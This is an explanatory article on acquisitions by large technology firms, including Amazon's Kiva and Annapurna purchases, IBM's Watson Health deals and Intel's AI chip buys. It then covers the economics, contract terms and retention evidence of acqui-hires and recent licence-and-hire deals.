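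In June 2018 Microsoft bought Bonsai, another Berkeley company, to help customers build control systems for industrial machines. Bonsai also used reinforcement learning, but with guidance from an engineer who knew the machine and did not need to know AI. The engineer divided a task into steps and defined success at each one, and a program then practised in a simulation until it could do the whole task. Microsoft called this approach "machine teaching". It offered the software to customers as Project Bonsai until 2023.

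Microsoft said it wanted to build autonomous systems for industry, and it then sold a product for that purpose. The deal also fits Vanian's account of the search for AI to sell to cloud customers.

### Facebook: faces, messages and a wristband

Facebook made its first notable AI purchase in June 2012, when it bought the Israeli company Face.com. Face.com already ran apps on Facebook that found people in photographs and suggested whom to tag. Facebook also gained researchers, including Yaniv Taigman, a founder of Face.com. He led the work on DeepFace, a 2014 system that could tell whether two photographs showed the same person almost as accurately as people can. In 2021 Facebook shut down its face-recognition system and said it would delete the stored face records of more than a billion people.

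In 2016, Facebook bought Masquerade, a Belarusian company whose app put animated masks on faces in selfies, and added similar effects to its own camera. It also bought Zurich Eye, a Swiss company working on software that lets a machine determine its own position from camera images. Zurich Eye's team joined Oculus, Facebook's virtual-reality business, whose headsets need this ability to track their wearer's movements without outside sensors.

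Facebook's speech and language deals centred on Messenger, its messaging app. Wit.ai, which it bought in January 2015, offered programmers a service that turned speech and text into instructions a computer could act on. Facebook kept the service open and made it free. That August it began testing M, an assistant inside Messenger that relied on human staff for requests the software could not handle. In 2017 it bought Ozlo, the maker of another assistant, and the team joined Messenger. Vanian and Facebook both describe the purpose of the purchase as improving Messenger.

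Facebook closed M in January 2018, less than six months after the Ozlo deal. The two purchases count as product deals because of what Facebook intended, but the assistant they might have contributed to never reached most users. Wit.ai survived as a developer tool, and programmers have since used it to add voice commands to apps for Facebook's headsets.

CB Insights' total of eight leaves out CTRL-Labs, a New York company, because Facebook announced the purchase in September 2019, three weeks after the count ended. The company's wristband picked up the electrical signals that nerves carry to the hand muscles, and software learned to translate them into commands, so a person could control a device with a slight movement of the fingers. Andrew Bosworth, who ran Facebook's virtual- and augmented-reality work, announced the deal and said the team would join his division to develop the technology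 for consumer products.

This is a well-documented case of buying into a new field, since Facebook said what the technology was for before it had any product that used it. Two or three years after the purchase, it still had none. In September 2025 the company, by then called Meta, began selling glasses with a built-in display that the wearer controls with a wristband of this kind.

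## What Amazon, IBM and Intel bought

Amazon, IBM and Intel each made large purchases that fit badly into a count of AI start-ups. Amazon ranks low in the counts by CB Insights and by Corrigan and colleagues. On a plain reading of their rules, neither count includes the two companies behind Amazon's warehouse robots and AI chips. IBM ranks high in Corrigan and colleagues' count but not in CB Insights'. Intel ranks high in both, but its most expensive purchase by far was not a start-up.

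| Company | Buyer | Year | Price | Why a count may leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiva Systems | Amazon | 2012 | $678 million | Made robots, and joined Amazon before 2014 |
| Annapurna Labs | Amazon | 2015 | $350 million (press report) | Its chips were not for AI at the time |
| Merge Healthcare | IBM | 2015 | $1 billion | Listed company selling medical-imaging software |
| Truven Health Analytics | IBM | 2016 | $2.6 billion | Established supplier of health data |
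| Mobileye | Intel | 2017 | $15.3 billion | Listed company |
| Habana Labs | Intel | 2019 | about $2 billion | Joined Intel after CB Insights' count ended |

The two counts differ partly because they cover different periods. Corrigan and colleagues' period ends four years after CB Insights', and both IBM and Intel kept buying companies during those years. IBM bought WDG Automation in 2020 and Databand.ai in 2022. In 2020, Intel bought SigOpt and Cnvrg.io, which both made tools for building AI models.

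### Amazon: robots for its own warehouses

Several of the companies Amazon bought were AI start-ups by any ordinary definition. Yap turned speech into text, Evi answered questions, and the Polish company Ivona turned text into speech. Together they did most of what a voice assistant has to do, and Amazon released its own, Alexa, in 2014.

Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company, made low, wheeled robots for warehouses. The robots drove under a set of shelves, lifted it and carried it to a worker, so workers didn't have to walk the aisles to collect the goods for each order. Central software assigned shelves to robots and kept hundreds of them from blocking one another. Planning of this kind is a long-standing topic in AI research, and Kiva's founders described their system in *AI Magazine* in 2008. However, CB Insights excludes robotics companies that mainly make hardware, which would rule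 out Kiva.

Amazon wanted the robots for its own use. In Amazon's announcement of the deal, its head of customer fulfilment, Dave Clark, called Kiva's technology "another way to improve productivity". The notes to the accounts in Amazon's *2014 Annual Report* give the same reason and record a final price of $678 million. Amazon valued Kiva's technology at $168 million and its customer relationships at only $17 million. It also recorded $560 million of goodwill, which it linked mainly to future sales growth and better productivity in its warehouses.

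Retailers such as Staples and Gap had used Kiva's robots, but Amazon stopped selling the system to other companies and kept it for itself, which fits the low value placed on customers. By the end of 2014 it had more than 15,000 robots at work. In October 2026 it had more than a million, according to a report on Amazon's earnings call from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Many of these are later designs, so the increase is not due to Kiva's technology alone, but Amazon's robotics division began with the purchase.

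The Kiva deal lowered costs in Amazon's retail business rather than leading to a product for sale. Amazon doesn't publish how much of its cost savings came from robots.

### From Annapurna Labs to Trainium

In January 2015 Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, gives a reported price of $350 million, which Amazon did not confirm at the time. Such figures can be unreliable. According to the same article, the press first reported that Amazon paid $500 million for Elemental Technologies that year, but the real price was $296 million.

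Amazon also bought Safaba Translation Systems in 2015. Safaba made machine translation software, so it counts as an AI company under almost any definition. Judging by its work when Amazon bought it, Annapurna was not an AI company. CB Insights includes chip makers only if their hardware supports AI work, and Annapurna's early chips handled network traffic and data storage.

Amazon needed such chips for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computing power. Each server in a data centre used part of its main processor to manage customers' network connections and storage. Annapurna's engineers moved that work to a separate card, which Amazon called Nitro, leaving more of the processor for customers. In 2018 Amazon introduced Graviton, a general-purpose processor designed by the same team. The team then designed chips for AI. Inferentia, which AWS customers could rent from 2019,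 ran trained neural networks. Trainium, which Amazon announced in 2020, was designed to train them.

Both AI chips are accelerators. Training and running a neural network mostly involves multiplying big tables of numbers, and an accelerator has many small units that do these multiplications at the same time. Most companies used accelerators from Nvidia, whose graphics processors suited the task. Amazon could use its own chip to avoid paying Nvidia's price for some of its computing.

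Amazon's reports for 2026 give the size of the chip business as a revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Amazon's report | Chips included | Annual run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Results for the last quarter of 2025 | Trainium and Graviton | over $10 billion |
| Shareholder letter, April 2026 | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro | over $20 billion |
| Results for the second quarter of 2026 | "Chips business" | over $25 billion |

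Converge Digest (2026) reports that Amazon's chip business grew by nearly 40 percent in the first quarter. That growth would have raised sales from $10 billion to only about $14 billion, so the inclusion of Nitro in the April figure probably explains much of the rest of the apparent doubling between the first two reports. None of the three figures covers Trainium alone.

The July figure is still very large for a business that began with a $350 million purchase. Amazon (2026) reported a run rate of $169 billion for AWS in the same quarter, so the chips brought in about 15 percent of AWS's revenue. In that quarter's results, Amazon also wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, had each made multi-year, "multi-gigawatt" commitments to use Trainium. Gigawatts here measure the electricity the chips will draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

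Amazon reported in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that it had received 1.4 million second-generation Trainium2 chips and that customers had reserved all of them. According to Converge Digest, customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on services tied to Trainium by the first quarter of 2026.

In his April letter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company's Trainium2 chip did about 30 percent more work per dollar than comparable graphics processors, and that Trainium3 improved on it by another 30 to 40 percent (Amazon, 2026). He expected Trainium, at full scale, to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. These are Amazon's own estimates, but customers have made large enough commitments to suggest that big buyers find the chips worth using.

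Jassy also estimated that the run rate would be about $50 billion if the chip business were a separate company selling chips to AWS and others. That number is higher partly because of when revenue is recorded. A chip company books the whole price when it sells a chip, while Amazon rents its chips out and collects the money over a working life of five or six years. Renting therefore makes current revenue look smaller in a fast-growing business.

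Amazon probably bought Annapurna in 2015 to make its servers cheaper and faster, since Annapurna's first chips did that and its AI chips, including Trainium, came four to five years later. A database that now relabelled Annapurna as an AI company would misleadingly make the purchase look like an early bet on AI.

### IBM: data and customers for Watson

IBM built its AI business around Watson, a question-answering system that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then tried to sell it to hospitals, banks and other organisations, which needed software for their own documents and records.

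In March 2015 IBM bought AlchemyAPI, a conventional AI start-up in Denver, for an undisclosed price. AlchemyAPI ran a service that programmers could use to analyze text. It identified the people and companies a text mentioned, its main topics, and whether its tone was positive or negative. IBM added the service to its Watson tools and in 2017 replaced it with one called Natural Language Understanding.

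IBM spent far more on health data. In April 2015 it set up a unit called Watson Health, and within a year it had bought or agreed to buy four companies:

- Phytel made software that helped medical practices find patients who were due for care.
- Explorys, which came out of the Cleveland Clinic, collected and analysed hospital records.
- Merge Healthcare sold software for storing and viewing medical scans.
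- Truven Health Analytics supplied insurance-claims data and analysis.

Fortune (2016) put IBM's spending on health companies at more than $4 billion in a year. If that total covers only Merge ($1 billion), Truven ($2.6 billion), Phytel and Explorys, the last two together cost at least $400 million.

Truven and Merge were established businesses, not start-ups. *IBM Watson Health Announces Plans to Acquire Truven Health Analytics for $2.6B* (2016), a notice from Veritas Capital, the investment firm that sold Truven, reports that Truven had more than 8,500 clients, including government agencies, employers, insurers and hospitals. Neither company fits the usual definition of an AI company, because they sold data and software that worked without AI. Both are much larger than AlchemyAPI in IBM's accounts for the period, but a database that labels companies by their own technology would include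 AlchemyAPI before either of them.

IBM was open about wanting the "expertise and data sets acquired through" Phytel, Explorys and Merge, as it wrote in its annual report for 2015 (IBM, 2016). An executive told investors in early 2017 that solving real problems took more than public data and algorithms, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *International Business Machines Corp (IBM) 2016 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. IBM then owned data sets with 100 million electronic health records, 200 million claims records and 30 billion images, and Watson Health had 7,000 employees. These totals can't be added together to count patients, since one person can have a health record, dozens of claims and thousands of images.

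The reasoning was sound but incomplete. Anyone can copy a published method, but medical records are private, so a company with more records than its rivals should be able to train better medical software. It could also sell that software to the acquired companies' existing customers, which were hospitals and insurers.

Using the data was harder. To train a program to spot early cancer in scans, IBM would need both the scans and reliable records of whether the same patients later developed cancer. Merge's customers had the scans, but the later diagnoses might be in Explorys hospital records or Truven insurance claims. The companies had built their databases separately and for different purposes, and removing names to protect privacy makes it harder to match a patient across them. Insurance claims also show what doctors billed for, which is not always what the patient had. Hospitals owned many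 of the images and could limit what IBM did with them.

Watson for Oncology, IBM's best-known medical product, suggested cancer treatments and did not depend on the acquired data. It learned mainly from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, partly through made-up cases. Doctors criticized some of its advice as unsuitable. An earlier project with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas cost the hospital about $62 million and ended without a system in use. These failures are therefore weak evidence about the value of the data, but they damaged the brand under which IBM was selling it.

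In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of the health data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, a private-equity firm. The sale included Truven's MarketScan collection of insurance claims, its Micromedex drug reference service, and imaging software from Merge. The new owner named the business Merative. The parties did not publish a price, but the press reported that it was more than $1 billion, around a quarter of what IBM had spent on the four companies.

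That comparison overstates IBM's loss, because IBM earned revenue from these businesses for six years before it sold them. The comparison also shows that the businesses had value without Watson. Hospitals and drug companies had paid for MarketScan and Micromedex before IBM bought them and kept paying after it sold them. IBM had expected that owning the data would give it better AI, and that part of the plan failed.

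### Intel: chips for AI and for cars

Intel made the main processors in most of the world's servers, but Nvidia dominated the market for chips that companies used to train neural networks. In 2016 Intel bought two start-ups to catch up. According to CIO Dive, it paid $350 million for Nervana and $400 million for Movidius.

Movidius designed low-power chips that let small devices interpret images. The Chinese drone maker DJI used them to help its drones avoid obstacles. Intel kept developing the design, and a later version became the AI unit in the laptop processors Intel released in late 2023.

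Nervana, a San Diego company founded in 2014, was designing a chip solely for deep learning. The design left out many functions of a graphics processor and placed fast memory close to the units that do the multiplication, so that they would spend less time waiting for data. After Intel bought the company, Naveen Rao, one of its founders, took charge of Intel's AI products. The first Nervana chip never went on general sale. In November 2019 Intel presented the first commercial versions, one for training neural networks and one for running trained ones.

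A month later Intel paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, an Israeli company with competing chips. Habana's Goya chip for running neural networks was already available, and it had announced Gaudi for training them. In early 2020 Intel stopped work on the Nervana training chip and said it would supply the Nervana chip for running networks only to meet existing commitments to customers. Rao left soon afterwards.

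Intel said that it made the choice after talking to customers, and that Habana offered a single programmable design for both training and running neural networks. This was an advantage because the two Nervana chips had different designs, so Intel would have had to write and maintain separate software for each, and programmers would have had to learn both. Gaudi also had built-in connections for Ethernet, the standard type of computer network, so customers could link many chips to train a large neural network using equipment they already knew.

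Intel paid $2 billion for Habana, a rival chipmaker, one month after presenting Nervana's chips, which suggests that it had already lost confidence in them. Intel did not release test results comparing the two companies' chips, so outsiders cannot tell whether Habana's were faster or only easier to sell.

Habana did not help Intel catch up with Nvidia either. Amazon began renting out Gaudi chips through AWS in 2021, and Intel released two further generations. Intel forecast $500 million of Gaudi sales for 2024 and then said it would miss the target, partly because customers found the software hard to use. In January 2025 it decided not to sell Falcon Shores, the chip it had planned as Gaudi's successor.

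Intel bought the Israeli company Mobileye in 2017 to enter the market for self-driving technology. Carmakers already fitted Mobileye's driver-assistance chips and software in millions of cars. Intel left the founder, Amnon Shashua, in charge and moved its own work on automated driving into the company. In October 2022 it listed Mobileye on the stock market again at a value of about $17 billion, only slightly more than it had paid, and kept most of the shares. Intel has sold more shares since then to raise money.

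### Different bets behind similar counts

Corrigan and colleagues credit Intel with 17 AI purchases, one fewer than Alphabet, which bought DeepMind, and IBM and Meta with 14 each. These counts don't show that the firms were after different things. IBM's best-documented deals brought in records and business customers, while those of Meta, then called Facebook, added features to its apps and headsets.

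Purchases of data, infrastructure and product lines also need different conditions to succeed. A buyer of data needs the right to use it, a way to combine it, and a model good enough to benefit from it. IBM had trouble with at least the last two. A firm that buys a product line, as Intel did with Mobileye, gets sales from the start and can judge the purchase by them, but it must keep persuading outside customers to buy. A purchase of infrastructure succeeds if the buyer has enough internal use for it.

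Comparing Amazon with Intel makes the last condition clearer. Intel spent $2.75 billion on Nervana, Movidius and Habana, nearly eight times the reported price of Annapurna, and had much more experience making chips. But to sell an accelerator, it had to persuade other companies to switch from Nvidia, even though programmers had spent more than a decade writing software for Nvidia's chips. Amazon could be its own first customer, and it used Trainium in its own services, including Bedrock, which lets AWS customers use AI models from many developers without handling the chips. By early 2026 Trainium ran most of the computing behind Bedrock. Jassy told investors in October that owning the chip gave AWS a lasting cost advantage, as Millward reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026).

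Intel also lost business to Annapurna's engineers. In the April letter, Jassy wrote that virtually all work on general-purpose processors ran on Intel chips until Graviton arrived, and that 98 percent of the 1,000 largest customers renting computers from AWS now used Graviton. Intel had missed the chance to buy Annapurna. Avigdor Willenz, an Israeli entrepreneur who had backed Annapurna, was also chairman of Habana, so Intel bought from the same circle of chip designers nearly five years after Amazon did.

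This explanation rests on a few deals, and skill or luck in designing the chips may have mattered as much as having an in-house customer. A better test will come when Amazon has to win over outside customers, as Intel had to with Gaudi. 鲍 reports that Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, which would turn its infrastructure into a product line.

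## Buying companies to hire their staff

In an acqui-hire, the acquirer mainly wants the staff and may close everything else. After Facebook bought the file-sharing service Drop.io in 2010, for example, it shut the service and gave the chief executive, Sam Lessin, a new role, according to *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg said of Facebook's purchases that year, "We buy companies to get excellent people." Amazon's purchase of Kiva and Intel's purchase of Mobileye were different, because Kiva's robots and Mobileye's chips would still have been useful if the founders had left.

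Deals made only for the staff tend to be small and are not very common, according to Toby Stuart of the University of California, Berkeley. In *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, an interview published by the economics consultancy Analysis Group, he said that technical staff are also a principal motive in many technology deals that bring a product. Most research on acqui-hires covers both kinds of deal because the databases don't record motives.

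### How an acqui-hire works

The founders and a few early investors negotiate the sale. Other employees usually have no say and often don't know about it (Kim, 2020, *Organizational Mismatch*). Eric Jackson, an executive at the payments company PayPal, learned from television news that eBay was buying his employer.

The acquirer typically interviews the staff much as it would job applicants and makes offers to those it wants. It often makes the purchase conditional on the most important people accepting.

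The acquirer's spending is divided between a price for the company's shares and pay for the staff who join. Investors in start-ups usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything for their ordinary shares. Suppose investors have put $6 million into a start-up with eight engineers, and an acquirer is willing to spend $15 million in all. If it pays $5 million for the shares, the investors take all of it and the founders receive nothing for their shares. The other $10 million goes to the engineers, an average of $1.25 million each, if they stay long enough to collect it. The acquirer spends the same total however it divides the money, so the founders and their investors can have opposite interests in the split. The acquirer has a reason to favour paying the staff, because it can withhold that money from people who leave.

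The acquirer also needs rights to the start-up's technology, even if it has no plans for the product. Otherwise the team's later work might look like misuse of their old employer's code. Chief Executive, a business magazine, notes that such buyers commonly take at least a licence.

Two kinds of contract terms discourage staff from leaving after an acquisition. Kim reports that deferred pay in start-up acquisitions typically takes the form of shares that vest, meaning that employees gain ownership of them in stages, over three or four years. An engineer who was promised $1 million in four yearly parts and left after 18 months would collect $250,000 and give up the rest. A non-compete clause bars a person from joining or founding a rival for a set time. Courts in California, where Apple, Google and Facebook are based, generally refuse to enforce these clauses against employees, but state law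 makes an exception for people who sell their stake in a business. An acquirer there can therefore bind a founder much more easily than an engineer, and has to rely on deferred pay to keep most of the team.

### What the Big Five's contracts contained

The FTC's study of the Big Five's unreported deals is the best evidence on how common these terms were. About 79 percent of the deals had deferred pay for founders and key employees, and about 77 percent had non-compete clauses. For 419 of the 616 deals above $1 million, the five firms also reported how many full-time, non-sales employees joined them. Most of these deals brought between one and ten people.

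The table gives the shares by price. The last column divides the lowest price in each band by ten people.

| Price of the deal | Deferred pay | Non-compete clause | 1 to 10 staff joined | Least the acquirer paid per person, if 1 to 10 joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $5 million | 57% | 57% | 87% | $0.1 million |
| $5 million to $10 million | 78% | 77% | 85% | $0.5 million |
| $10 million to $25 million | 90% | 88% | 62% | $1 million |
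| $25 million to $50 million | 83% | 81% | 31% | $2.5 million |
| $50 million to the reporting threshold | 89% | 84% | 25% | $5 million |
| Above the reporting threshold | 87% | 85% | 0% | – |

The shares in the top row are low partly because more than a fifth of the transactions between $1 million and $5 million were minority stakes or licences, which give an acquirer little reason to make the staff commit to staying.

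Among deals worth $10 million to $25 million with a known staff count, 62 percent brought in ten people or fewer, so the acquirer paid at least $1 million per person. The price was often much higher. A $20 million deal for five people, for example, works out at $4 million each. In deals in the same price range that brought in 11 to 50 people, the acquirer paid between $0.2 million and about $2.3 million per person.

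Price per head differs from what each person received, because part of the price went to investors and the price also covered code, patents and any customers. Deferred pay could come on top of the price, so the acquirer's full cost may have been higher. The FTC also found a correlation of 0.74 (on a logarithmic scale) between price and the number of people who joined, so staff numbers alone could account for about 55 percent of the variation in price. But larger companies usually have more technology and customers too, so the correlation doesn't prove that acquirers set prices by the number of staff.

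In a smaller study of acqui-hires alone, Chatterji and Patro found 98 in the technology industry between 2009 and 2013 by searching press releases and the internet, according to *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024). The average deal brought in about six people, and most deals cost between $2.5 million and $7.5 million. For a team of six, that is about $0.4 million to $1.25 million per person.

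Among the decade's well-known AI deals, Google's 2013 purchase of Geoffrey Hinton's company, DNNresearch, is the clearest example of buying a company to hire its staff, since it had three people and no product. Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu also bid for it. Google did not announce the price.

### Why not just hire the people?

A firm that wants six engineers could offer them jobs without paying their investors. Kim gives three reasons to buy the company instead. First, people who have learned to work together may be worth more as a team than separately. Research on start-ups and groups of inventors has found that when a team unexpectedly loses a member, the others do worse for a long time. Second, outsiders can't easily tell who did the best work in a small company, and buying all of it avoids having to guess. Third, the acquirer can usually attach stronger terms to a purchase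 than to an ordinary job offer.

Stuart adds that engineers with certain skills are scarce in places such as the San Francisco Bay Area, and that a start-up's staff have often already worked on the problem the acquirer wants to solve. Both points applied to deep learning after 2012.

Bar-Isaac and colleagues doubt that keeping a team together can explain acqui-hiring, because firms regularly hire whole teams of specialists without buying their employer. They also cite a finding that acquirers split up more than 20 percent of acqui-hired teams. *Acqui-hires*, a study of what happens to such teams after the sale, found that acquirers kept a team whole and gave its founder a high-status job when the start-up's know-how was disruptive, and dispersed the team when it was not. Founders were more likely to leave early when the acquirer's approach didn't suit the type of know-how.

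### Whether the people stayed

Kim's study, first circulated as *Predictable Exodus*, is the largest test of whether acquired employees stay. He used US Census records to find about 3,700 high-tech start-ups under ten years old that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. He compared 230,000 of their employees with 1.6 million regular hires who joined the same acquirers in the same year, matched by earnings, age and gender. He left out founders and the earliest employees, who may have had a say in the sale, and anyone who stayed with the acquirer for less than two quarters.

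In the first year after the purchase, 34 percent of the acquired workers left, compared with 12 percent of the regular hires. The gap then narrowed, and over three years the acquired workers were about 15 percent more likely to leave.

Kim's explanation is that regular hires chose their new employer and acquired workers did not. To test this, he measured how entrepreneurial each company was by the share of its former employees who had moved on to start-ups. He classed a pair as mismatched if the acquired company scored higher than its acquirer. Acquired workers in mismatched pairs were roughly 50 percent more likely to leave in the first year than other acquired workers. For regular hires, coming from a more entrepreneurial employer made no significant difference, which supports the idea that choice matters.

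The records don't show whether people resigned or lost their jobs. Kim checked whether acquired workers who left were more likely than other leavers to become unemployed and found no major difference, which suggests that mass dismissals do not explain the gap.

Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, used more than 30 million résumés to study two decades of purchases of venture-backed companies. They matched each acquired employee with similar people whom the same acquirer had hired directly that year. According to Bar-Isaac and colleagues' account of the study, acquired employees stayed for 1.75 years on average and direct hires for 3.1 years. The gap was wider for senior staff and people with advanced degrees, and departures were highest in executive, technical, sales and business-development jobs, so acquirers were losing the people they had most reason to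 keep. An average stay of 1.75 years is also much shorter than a three- or four-year vesting schedule, which means many who left probably gave up deferred pay.

Stuart thinks that many acquired employees leave because they had chosen to work at a small company and don't suit a large one. Employees who held shares in the start-up may also leave because they made enough from the sale to take a risk on something new.

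In Chatterji and Patro's study of 98 acqui-hires, the acquirers did much better, keeping 90 percent of the workers for more than a year. The results probably differ because the studies cover different kinds of deal.

| Study | Deals covered | Typical size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and Patro | 98 technology acqui-hires, 2009 to 2013 | About 6 workers | 90% stayed more than a year |
| Kim | 3,700 high-tech start-ups, 1990 to 2011 | About 62 workers, not counting founders | 34% left in the first year, against 12% of regular hires |
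| Ng and Stuart | Companies backed by venture capital, over two decades | Not given | Average stay of 1.75 years, against 3.1 for direct hires |

The 3,700 start-ups in Kim's study had 230,000 workers, or about 62 each, which is ten times the size of Chatterji and Patro's average team. An acquirer buying a six-person start-up has probably picked everyone and promised each of them deferred pay, whereas many of the staff of a 60-person company come with the purchase without being individually chosen. The figures from Kim and from Ng and Stuart are therefore better evidence about buying start-ups in general than about buying small AI teams, which none of the three studies examines separately.

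The three people at DNNresearch stayed at Google longer than average. Sutskever left at the end of 2015 to help found OpenAI, Krizhevsky left in 2017 and Hinton in 2023. Siri's founders had nearly all the traits that predict an early exit, and two of them did leave early.

Acquirers can reduce departures. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024) found that the gap in departure rates between acquired workers and regular hires was smaller when the start-up's founders stayed together, when the acquirer ran the company as a separate unit, and among workers who had been at the start-up longer. Google kept DeepMind as a largely separate unit after buying it.

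### Buying a rival employer

Economists have proposed two ways acqui-hires can do harm even if the start-up never competed with the acquirer's products. In one, described by Bar-Isaac and colleagues, an acquirer may buy a start-up to remove a rival bidder for workers. This would also explain why the acquirer pays the investors at all.

The basic model has one worker, the start-up that employs her and one possible acquirer. Suppose she produces $1 million of value at the start-up and would produce $1.1 million at the acquirer. Working at the start-up is also worth $200,000 to her, perhaps because she believes in its mission. Neither company can pay her less than $300,000.

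If the acquirer offers her a job, the two companies bid against each other. The acquirer can offer at most $1.1 million, so the start-up can keep her by paying $900,000, because working there is worth another $200,000 to her. If the acquirer buys the start-up instead, nobody bids against the acquirer. It pays the owners $700,000, the profit they would have made by keeping her at the lowest wage, and then pays her $300,000.

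| | No acquirer | Acquirer tries to hire her | Acquirer buys the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where she works | Start-up | Start-up | Acquirer |
| Her pay | $300,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| Her pay plus personal benefit | $500,000 | $1.1 million | $300,000 |
| Start-up owners receive | $700,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Acquirer's profit | – | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.1 million |

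The purchase is profitable for the acquirer even though it moves the worker to a firm where the total benefit is lower. The worker loses the most and would have been better off if the acquirer had never appeared. If she were worth more than $1.2 million to the acquirer, the move would be efficient, but she would still earn less than in a bidding contest.

The result holds under several changes to the model. If the acquirer can credibly threaten to poach the worker after a failed bid, the start-up's owners will accept a lower price, and wasteful purchases can happen even when the worker gets no personal benefit from the start-up. But an acquirer that needs only a few of a start-up's employees may do better to hire them directly, because buying the company means paying for all of them. So the model predicts that acqui-hires will mostly involve small companies, as figures from the FTC and from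 Chatterji and Patro suggest.

This argument relies heavily on the assumption that very few employers can make full use of the worker's skills. If several other firms want her, she can leave for one of them after the sale, so the acquirer has to pay her properly. The competition for DNNresearch and DeepMind suggests that leading deep-learning researchers had several possible employers. Engineers in a narrower speciality may have had fewer. Large employers have also restrained competition for staff. In the late 2000s Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed not to recruit each other's employees, and they later paid $415 million to settle the resulting lawsuit.

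The lowest-wage outcome is hard to reconcile with the FTC's evidence on deferred pay for founders and key employees, most of whom were promised extra money. The model fits ordinary employees better, because they have no control over the sale. Bar-Isaac and colleagues argue that owning a few shares doesn't change this unless the shares give a worker some power over the decision.

### Hiring people to keep them from a competitor

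Benkert and colleagues describe a different danger, which they call talent hoarding. A firm may buy a start-up to keep its staff from a competitor, even though the firm can't use them well itself.

In their model, two equal rivals compete in one market and the start-up operates in an unrelated one. Each rival is either a good or a poor match for the start-up's staff, and only that rival knows which. One rival finds the start-up first and can make an offer before the other. By assumption, a good match raises the joint profit of acquirer and start-up, and a poor match lowers it.

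Suppose that each rival earns $100 million and the start-up earns $10 million. A poorly matched firm that buys the start-up pays $10 million to raise its profit by $5 million, to $105 million, for a net loss of $5 million. If it doesn't buy and its rival is a good match, the rival will buy the start-up and the firm's own profit will fall by $20 million, to $80 million. The firm therefore does better by buying if the probability that its rival is a good match is above 25 percent (5/20), even though the staff would have been more productive at the start-up or at the rival.

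The same could happen with a patent, but the firm could then license it to its rival and both would gain. A firm doesn't own its employees and can't license their skills in the same way, so the waste is harder to undo.

Customers lose the start-up's product but may benefit from a more efficient acquirer. Suppose that consumers gain $108 million in total if no purchase happens, $102 million after a poor match and $114 million after a good one. If the chance of a good match is 50 percent, the average after a purchase is also $108 million. Above 50 percent, consumers gain on average from acqui-hires. Below 25 percent, poorly matched firms don't buy, so acqui-hires harm consumers on average only when the chance is between 25 and 50 percent. A regulator that can't tell good matches from poor ones would have trouble knowing when a ban would help.

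Benkert and colleagues also extended the model to cover a recession. In this version, firms that hoard talent always hire more in good times and may dismiss more of the acquired staff in bad times.

Hoarding is less likely when both rivals know about the start-up and bid at the same time, when the founders can bargain for a high price, or when there are many competitors. It is more likely when a dominant firm faces one challenger. The paper cites the FTC's study as evidence that most targets were young, small and probably little known, so one firm could easily discover a start-up before its rivals did. That is reasonable for many of the Big Five's deals but not for the most famous AI ones, since several firms knew about DNNresearch and DeepMind before Google bought them.

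### The case for acqui-hires

Defenders of acqui-hires argue that such purchases move skilled people to firms that can make better use of them, and that the start-up's product often had little future. Both models allow for this. In Bar-Isaac and colleagues' model, the move is efficient when the worker is sufficiently more productive at the acquirer, and in Benkert and colleagues' model, a good match raises joint profits. Neither paper estimates how often acqui-hires are harmful.

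An engineer who joins a start-up risks its product failing, but may still get a payout if a large firm buys the team. Stuart emphasises that this prospect makes more people willing to join start-ups and more investors willing to back them. Bar-Isaac and colleagues' basic model leaves this incentive out because its worker has no shares and so gets nothing from the sale.

Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that acquisition substantially raised the rate at which a start-up's employees later founded their own companies. This weakens the argument that acquirers keep talent out of the start-up sector for long, but it also means that they may lose the skills they paid for.

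### From hiring events to licence-and-hire deals

A firm can also hire a start-up's staff without buying the company. The Big Five reported 101 such hiring events to the FTC, which did not publish what they cost or whether the firms also licensed the start-ups' technology.

Since 2024 large firms have combined the two openly, in deals far bigger than the typical acqui-hire of the 2010s.

| Hiring firm and start-up | Date | Main terms |
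|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Founders and about 66% of employees moved to Amazon |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Licence, and both founders returned to Google |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | 49% stake for about $14 billion, and the chief executive moved to Meta |
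| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | Licence for about $2.4 billion, and the chief executive and some researchers moved |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion for a licence, and leading staff moved |

The figures for Inflection and Adept come from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. Adept's 66 percent is well above the FTC's 25 percent threshold for a hiring event, so the deal would have been on the earlier list if it had happened in the 2010s. Meta's deal is a hybrid because Meta also bought shares in Scale AI.

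The money reaches the same people as in an acqui-hire, but by a different route. Microsoft paid Inflection for the licence, and Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. The staff who moved negotiated their pay with Microsoft. The main difference is that the start-up continues to exist, with the staff who were not offered jobs at the larger firm. In *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, the investment firm Founder Collective estimated that about 150 employees were left behind across the deals it looked at. It also warned that employees' shares can be worthless even when a deal looks like a success.

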